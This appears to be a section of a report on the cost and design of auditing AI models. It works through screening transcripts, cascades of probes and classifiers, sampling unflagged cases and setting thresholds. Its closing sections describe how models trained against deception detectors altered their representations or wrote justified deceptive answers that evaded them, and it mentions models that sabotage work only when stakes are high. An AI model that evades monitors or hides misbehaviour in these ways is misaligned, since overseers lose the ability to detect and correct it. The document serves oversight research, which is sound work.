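An auditor with $1 million for deep checks can do 200 at $5,000 each, but may have 10,000 or even a million transcripts to choose from. Screening every transcript first lets the auditor spend the money on those most likely to be bad. In the example below, this finds nine out of ten bad transcripts for about 1% of the cost of deep-checking every transcript. A better deep check would not find the remaining one in ten, because the screen never selects it for checking.

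### Counting flags and misses

The base rate is the share of cases that are really bad, and a screen's sensitivity is the share of those that it flags. Its false-positive rate, as before, is the share of harmless cases it flags. A case can be a transcript, a feature in a dictionary or a whole model version. If screening a case costs s and a deep check costs D, then

expected cost per case = s + share flagged × D

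share flagged = base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate.

Suppose 10 of 10,000 transcripts are bad, and the screen has 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate. It flags nine of the bad transcripts and about 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones, so the auditor does about 109 deep checks and misses one bad transcript. The deep checks cost about $545,000. Screening with a language model at 20 cents per transcript would add $2,000, and screening with a probe would add almost nothing. Either way, the total is about $55 per transcript screened.

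The $5,000 price of a deep check is an assumption. It would cover 30 hours of an analyst's time at $125 an hour and four full attribution graphs for 1,000-token prompts on the large reference model, but not the dictionaries the graphs rely on. At 30 hours each, 109 deep checks would take about 20 person-months, which is most of the time a team the size of Apollo's has in four months.

Only nine of the 109 flagged transcripts are bad, so finding each bad transcript costs about $60,000. Most of the money goes on harmless transcripts because there are 999 of them for every bad one. The total cost therefore depends mainly on the false-positive rate and hardly on how often the model misbehaves. *StepShield* (2026), a study of monitors for AI agents, found this in practice. In a monitor it tested, a first stage of fixed text patterns settled about 74% of agents' steps and passed the rest to a language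 model. Raising the share of rogue behaviour from 1% to 20% increased the share passed on only from 25.1% to 26.9%.

Even a poor screen can be worth using, because it does better than random choice whenever its sensitivity is higher than its false-positive rate. If the auditor chose 109 transcripts at random, they would include a bad one only about a tenth of the time. The falsification probe that caught only 19% of cases at a 1% false-positive rate would find about two of the ten bad transcripts, if it kept those rates on whole transcripts.

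### Working backwards from a budget

An auditor who can afford only 200 deep checks can calculate how accurate the screen has to be:

highest false-positive rate = (deep checks − bad cases flagged) ÷ harmless cases.

The table assumes 90% sensitivity.

| Transcripts | Bad transcripts | Bad ones flagged | Checks left for false alarms | Highest false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 9 | 191 | 1.9% |
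| 1 million | 10 | 9 | 191 | 0.019% |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 900 | None | Not achievable |

If the audit covers a hundred times as many transcripts but still has only ten bad ones, the screen's false-positive rate must be a hundred times lower, or 0.019%, to keep the checks within the same budget. At a rate of 1%, the screen would produce about 10,000 false alarms, which would cost $50 million to check. None of the deception screens described earlier comes close to 0.019%.

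The last row is less of a problem than it looks, because an auditor doesn't need to find every bad transcript if one in 1,000 is bad. A screen with a 1% false-positive rate would flag about 10,900 transcripts, and a random sample of 200 of those would include about 17 bad ones. That is enough to confirm the problem and study its causes. Auditors need very accurate screens mainly for rare behaviour, such as a model that sabotages its developer's work only when the stakes are high.

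An auditor can also rank transcripts by their screen scores and check the top 200. This always fits the budget, but as the number of harmless transcripts grows, more of them score highly by chance and push harmful ones out of the top 200.

### Adding a stage in between

If one screen produces too many false alarms, the auditor can run a second screen that uses more compute on whatever the first flags. *Agentic Security* (2026), a review of AI tools for finding security flaws, explains that when the two screens make independent errors, multiplying their sensitivities gives the combined sensitivity, and multiplying their false-positive rates gives the combined false-positive rate.

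In one example, 5% of cases are bad. The first screen has 90% sensitivity and a 30% false-positive rate, and the second has 85% sensitivity and a 10% false-positive rate. Running the second screen on the cases flagged by the first raises the share of flagged cases that are bad from 14% to 57%. But it also raises the share of bad cases missed from 10% to 23.5%, because the combined sensitivity is 0.90 × 0.85, or 76.5%.

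The second screen and the deep check receive only the cases that the first screen flagged, so they can remove flags but not add them. An attribution graph might reveal exactly what went wrong in a transcript that the first screen missed, but nobody will draw one because the transcript was never flagged. The first screen should therefore have a low threshold for flagging, and later stages should remove most of the false alarms.

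To reduce misses, the auditor has to run both screens on everything and investigate a case if either one flags it. Two screens that each miss 10% of bad cases would together miss only 1%, if their misses were independent. But using both also produces nearly twice as many false alarms as using one.

Shared errors take away most of this benefit. Suppose that 5% of bad transcripts contain no sign that either screen can detect, and that the misses are otherwise independent. If each screen still misses 10% on its own, 5.3% of bad transcripts get past both, instead of 1%. A third or fourth screen with the same blind spot could not bring that figure below 5%.

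*Agentic Security* warns that two monitors built from the same family of models tend to fail on the same inputs, even with different prompts. An auditor will probably gain more by pairing a probe with a monitor that reads text. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found some evidence for this at Anthropic in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. On attempts to get help with weapons, a probe's scores agreed less with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. But the probe and the classifiers were trained on largely the same examples, so they could all miss a kind of attack those examples lacked.

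Adding a stage also has to save more than it costs. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) gives a simple test for two stages, in which the cheap one pays for itself if

share of cases it settles > its cost ÷ the next stage's cost.

A 20-cent reading before a $5,000 deep check saves money if it settles more than one case in 25,000. This counts only the cost of testing, and the reading may miss a real problem in some of the cases it settles.

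With three or more stages, the auditor has to compare the total compute used with and without each one, because a large overall saving can hide a useless stage. The same paper describes stages that take 1, 2 and 100 units per case, in which the first settles nothing and the second settles 99% of cases. The average is 1 + 2 + 0.01 × 100 = 4 units, 25 times less than sending every case to the last stage, but dropping the first stage would reduce it to 3. The paper also recommends tracking how many cases each stage settles, because a stage that saved compute at first can stop doing so as the cases change.

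### Cascades already in use

Companies already use such sequences of tests, called cascades, to block dangerous requests. In 2025, McKenzie and colleagues described their cascade as the first to pass cases from activation probes to language-model monitors. Anthropic's is the best documented. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the company's original text classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points.

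Cunningham and colleagues compared that design with three newer ones. In each test, people tried to get past the safeguards and extract detailed answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A jailbreak counted as serious if it worked on more than five of eight target questions.

| System | Relative compute | Serious jailbreaks per 1,000 attempts | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
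| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both together | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| A small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The formula for average compute shows why the probe saved so much. In the third system, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second classifier uses 1 unit, the average is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, 77% of it from the first classifier. A probe uses almost no compute and passed on 5.5% of traffic, so the average fell to about 0.055 units, about an eighth as much. The last system used about a fortieth as much compute as the single classifier in the second row, although some of that saving came from a newer classifier and better software.

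The security results are less certain than the compute savings. Testers found one serious jailbreak in 198,000 attempts on the last system and two in 226,000 on the single classifier, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The refusal rates come from real traffic, but nobody knows how many harmful requests in that traffic got through.

Kramár and colleagues tested a different rule for Google's Gemini. Their probe dismissed requests with low scores, flagged those with high scores, and sent only the uncertain ones to a language model. Sending about 8% of requests to the language model gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or the language model alone. The combination could outperform Gemini 2.5 Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost, though the error bars were wide. Beyond a certain point, sending more requests to the language model made the results worse because its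 wrong answers replaced correct ones from the probe.

These systems look for misuse by people, which is easier to label than deception by a model. OpenAI uses a cascade to detect misbehaviour by the models themselves. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists its layers in order: activation probes, a model that reviews activity, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and a human response. OpenAI tests the cascade with recorded incidents and simulated attacks.

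An auditor could put a $5,000 deep check at the end of a similar cascade. Suppose a probe flagged 5.5% of a million transcripts and a language model read those 55,000 at 20 cents each, for $11,000. If that left 0.05% of the total, as in Anthropic's system, deep checks on the remaining 500 transcripts would cost $2.5 million. Even with error rates like those of a mature system for detecting misuse, the $1 million budget would cover fewer than half of those checks.

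### Checking what the screen didn't flag

The only direct way to learn what a screen misses is to examine some of the cases it passed. Similarly, financial auditors commonly test every transaction above a certain size and a random sample of the rest.

An auditor who deep-checks n random unflagged transcripts and finds no bad ones can be about 95% confident that no more than 3/n of the unflagged transcripts are bad, provided the deep check never misses a bad transcript. If a share p of the unflagged transcripts is bad, the chance of finding none in n checks is (1 − p)^n. This falls below 5% when p is greater than about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

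Clean checks are much weaker evidence when bad cases are rare. In the first example, 100 clean checks would cost $500,000 and show only that at most 3% of the 9,891 unflagged transcripts are bad. That could still be nearly 300 bad transcripts, compared with the nine the screen found. Lowering the limit to one in 1,000 would take 3,000 clean checks and cost $15 million.

A few random deep checks are still useful for detecting a screen that has failed badly. Finding one bad transcript among 40 would suggest a couple of hundred more, and the auditor should then stop trusting the screen. For tighter limits, cheaper checks make more sense. At the $18 assumed earlier for one agent investigation, 3,000 would cost $54,000. If the agent recognises only half of the bad transcripts, the limit doubles to about 0.2%, which is still far lower than 100 deep checks could provide.

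The auditor can also plant transcripts of known misbehaviour and count how many the screen flags. Here the 3/n rule bounds the miss rate itself, so if the screen flags all 300 planted cases, it probably misses no more than 1% of cases like them. Each planted case should go through the entire cascade, because a later stage may discard something an earlier one flagged. Planted misbehaviour may be more obvious than real misbehaviour, so the real miss rate could be higher. A random sample of real transcripts doesn't have this bias, so it makes sense to use both.

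### What should trigger a deep check?

Screening transcripts helps an auditor choose what to examine within one model. The auditor also needs to decide which model versions warrant an internal investigation.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) explains how companies' internal auditors make a similar choice. They rank an organisation's risks and examine the largest first, instead of covering each department in turn. The head of internal audit proposes the plan and the board approves it. Gomez and colleagues find that audits of the model itself give the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but cost the most, disrupt releases the most and go out of date fastest. Audits of governance cost less and stay valid for longer.

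Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so an annual audit would examine roughly one in three. This suggests timing internal investigations in response to events instead of on a fixed schedule. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends combining periodic deep assessments with automated monitoring and reviews prompted by major changes, such as a release or a serious incident.

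A new training method is a good reason for a deep check because the screen's measured error rates may no longer apply. The forum post *astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI as saying it takes "very seriously" a decrease in its ability to monitor GPT-6 Astra through the model's written reasoning. OpenAI added that similar decreases in future models would probably soon leave it much less confident of detecting many kinds of misbehaviour. An auditor who had tested a text monitor on the previous model would have to test it again on Astra before relying on it.

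A training run may also need checking before it ends. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document a run's safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning. If regulators adopted this, the auditor could inspect the model each time the developer had to document the run's safety.

A large internal difference between two versions of a model could also trigger an expensive check. The comparison of average activations described earlier costs only cents, so an auditor could run it after every update and investigate any difference larger than those from previous harmless updates. A small difference shouldn't cancel a check that is due for another reason, since broad training can change a model without leaving a clear trace.

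Auditors can then use the same two-stage approach inside the model. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) describe how OpenAI researchers studied a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on narrow, harmful data. The researchers first selected the SAE features whose activations had changed most. They then strengthened or weakened each one, generated many answers, and had a language model judge whether the unwanted behaviour changed. Testing every feature this way would take far more compute, but the first step would miss any feature that caused the behaviour without a large change in its activations.

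After an incident, the auditor has a confirmed bad case, so a deep check won't be wasted on a false alarm. That makes it a better use of compute than a deep check on a transcript flagged by a screen with a 1% false-positive rate. It also produces a labelled example for testing future screens, and such examples are scarce for deception.

Some safety claims need a deep check even if the screen flags few or no transcripts. If a developer argues that its model doesn't recognise tests, or can't carry out a long plan without writing it down, the model's answers alone can't show whether that is true. The auditor should then examine the model's internals, because the developer's argument depends on them.

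The auditor and the developer should agree on these triggers before the audit begins. Otherwise, a developer in a hurry to release a model could argue that the new training method is only a small change.

### Who should set the threshold?

Developers choose thresholds for their own purposes, so an auditor can't simply copy them. Kramár and colleagues count a percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a percentage point of missed attacks, because they want to avoid blocking ordinary users and real attacks are very rare.

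In the audit of 10,000 transcripts, one percentage point of false alarms means about 100 deep checks, or $500,000. Ten percentage points of misses means one of the ten bad transcripts. Under the same weights, it would be worth spending up to $500,000 to find one more bad transcript. With a million transcripts and the same ten bad ones, it would be worth spending up to $50 million. The right threshold depends on each audit's base rate and how much harm a missed case could do.

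The developer benefits from a high threshold, since fewer flags mean fewer embarrassing findings and less delay. An auditor who charges for each deep check benefits from a low one. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors define their own measures and criteria instead of confirming the developer's. A regulator could limit the effect of both incentives by setting a maximum miss rate for each kind of harm and letting the auditor find the threshold that achieves it. The regulator shouldn't set the threshold directly, because the same probe score can mean something different in the next model.

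Whoever sets the threshold should do so before seeing which cases it flags, and publish it with the estimated error rates. Someone also has to check that the screen covers everything it is supposed to. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose that Apollo's evaluators test developers' claims about their monitors from inside those companies, including claims that the monitors cover every internal use of AI agents, would detect a rogue deployment, and can themselves be trusted. Coverage matters as much as accuracy, since a monitor with 90% sensitivity that covers 80% of activity catches only 72% of bad cases if they are spread evenly.

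### When developers know the screen

Once a developer knows which screen an auditor uses, its models may learn to pass that screen without behaving better. This can happen most directly if the developer penalises a model during training whenever a detector flags it. *All Publications*, a page of summaries from the research group FAR.AI, describes work on training models against deception detectors. Some models changed their internal representations so that the detector no longer worked, and others wrote deceptive answers with justifications that got past it. Combining the detector's penalty with a strong enough penalty for drifting from the original model could prevent both. This is encouraging for developers who want to train with detectors, but an auditor would have to verify that the penalty for drifting had been strong enough.

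A developer can also weaken a screen without training against it. If staff test ten checkpoints with the auditor's probe and release the one with the lowest score, they may be choosing the one on which the probe works worst, even if they don't intend to. The same selection can happen over several generations of models, as developers keep the methods that produce good audit results.

The simplest defence is to hold some tests back. Cunningham and colleagues did this when they compared their classifiers, using only attacks from people whose earlier attempts were not in the training data. An auditor could train a private probe for each audit, using new examples and a layer the developer can't predict. The examples and labels would be the main expense. The auditor could also ask whether the developer used any detector in training or to choose between checkpoints, and check the answer against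 the training records.

Tests are hard to keep secret when the auditor works on the developer's computers, as auditors inside OpenAI and Anthropic do. Each audit report also reveals something about the tests behind it. Auditors will therefore have to replace their private tests regularly, and may want to report results by type of problem without identifying individual prompts. Random deep checks are harder to prepare for because there is no fixed screen to pass.

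### Would complete audits work better?

Screens that use little compute may be unable to detect some flaws. An audit could instead cover fewer models and investigate each one thoroughly, whatever the screens show.

Suppose auditors have $10 million to check 25 model versions, one of which has a serious hidden flaw. If they spend it all on a complete audit of one version chosen at random, they have a 4% chance of choosing the flawed one, and may still miss the flaw. They could instead spend $400,000 on each version, starting with screens. The single complete audit is more likely to find the flaw only if the smaller audits would find it less than 4% of the time. That is unlikely for familiar problems, but possible for a model that hides its behaviour well. A complete audit might do no better on such a model, since even SAEs and activation oracles hardly helped on the hardest AuditBench models.

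Auditors could sensibly screen every version and occasionally give a complete audit to one chosen at random. Developers couldn't prepare for the complete audit by passing the screens. Anything auditors found in it that the screens had missed would help them improve the screens for all the other versions.

A law could instead require developers to pay for deep checks, for example by spending 1% of a model's training compute cost on them. For the large reference model, that would be about $2 million, enough for 410 deep checks. An audit of 10,000 transcripts could then use a screen with a false-positive rate of up to 4.0%, instead of 1.9%. The checks would still take 77 person-months of analysts' time, and qualified analysts may be harder to find than the money.

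Even if a law made developers pay for deep checks, any plausible spending requirement would be too small to cover every transcript. Deep-checking all 10,000 would cost $50 million, a quarter of the assumed cost of training the model, and would take more than 150 person-years. If the developer could choose which transcripts to check, it might spend the required amount on easy cases, so the law would have to let the auditor choose.
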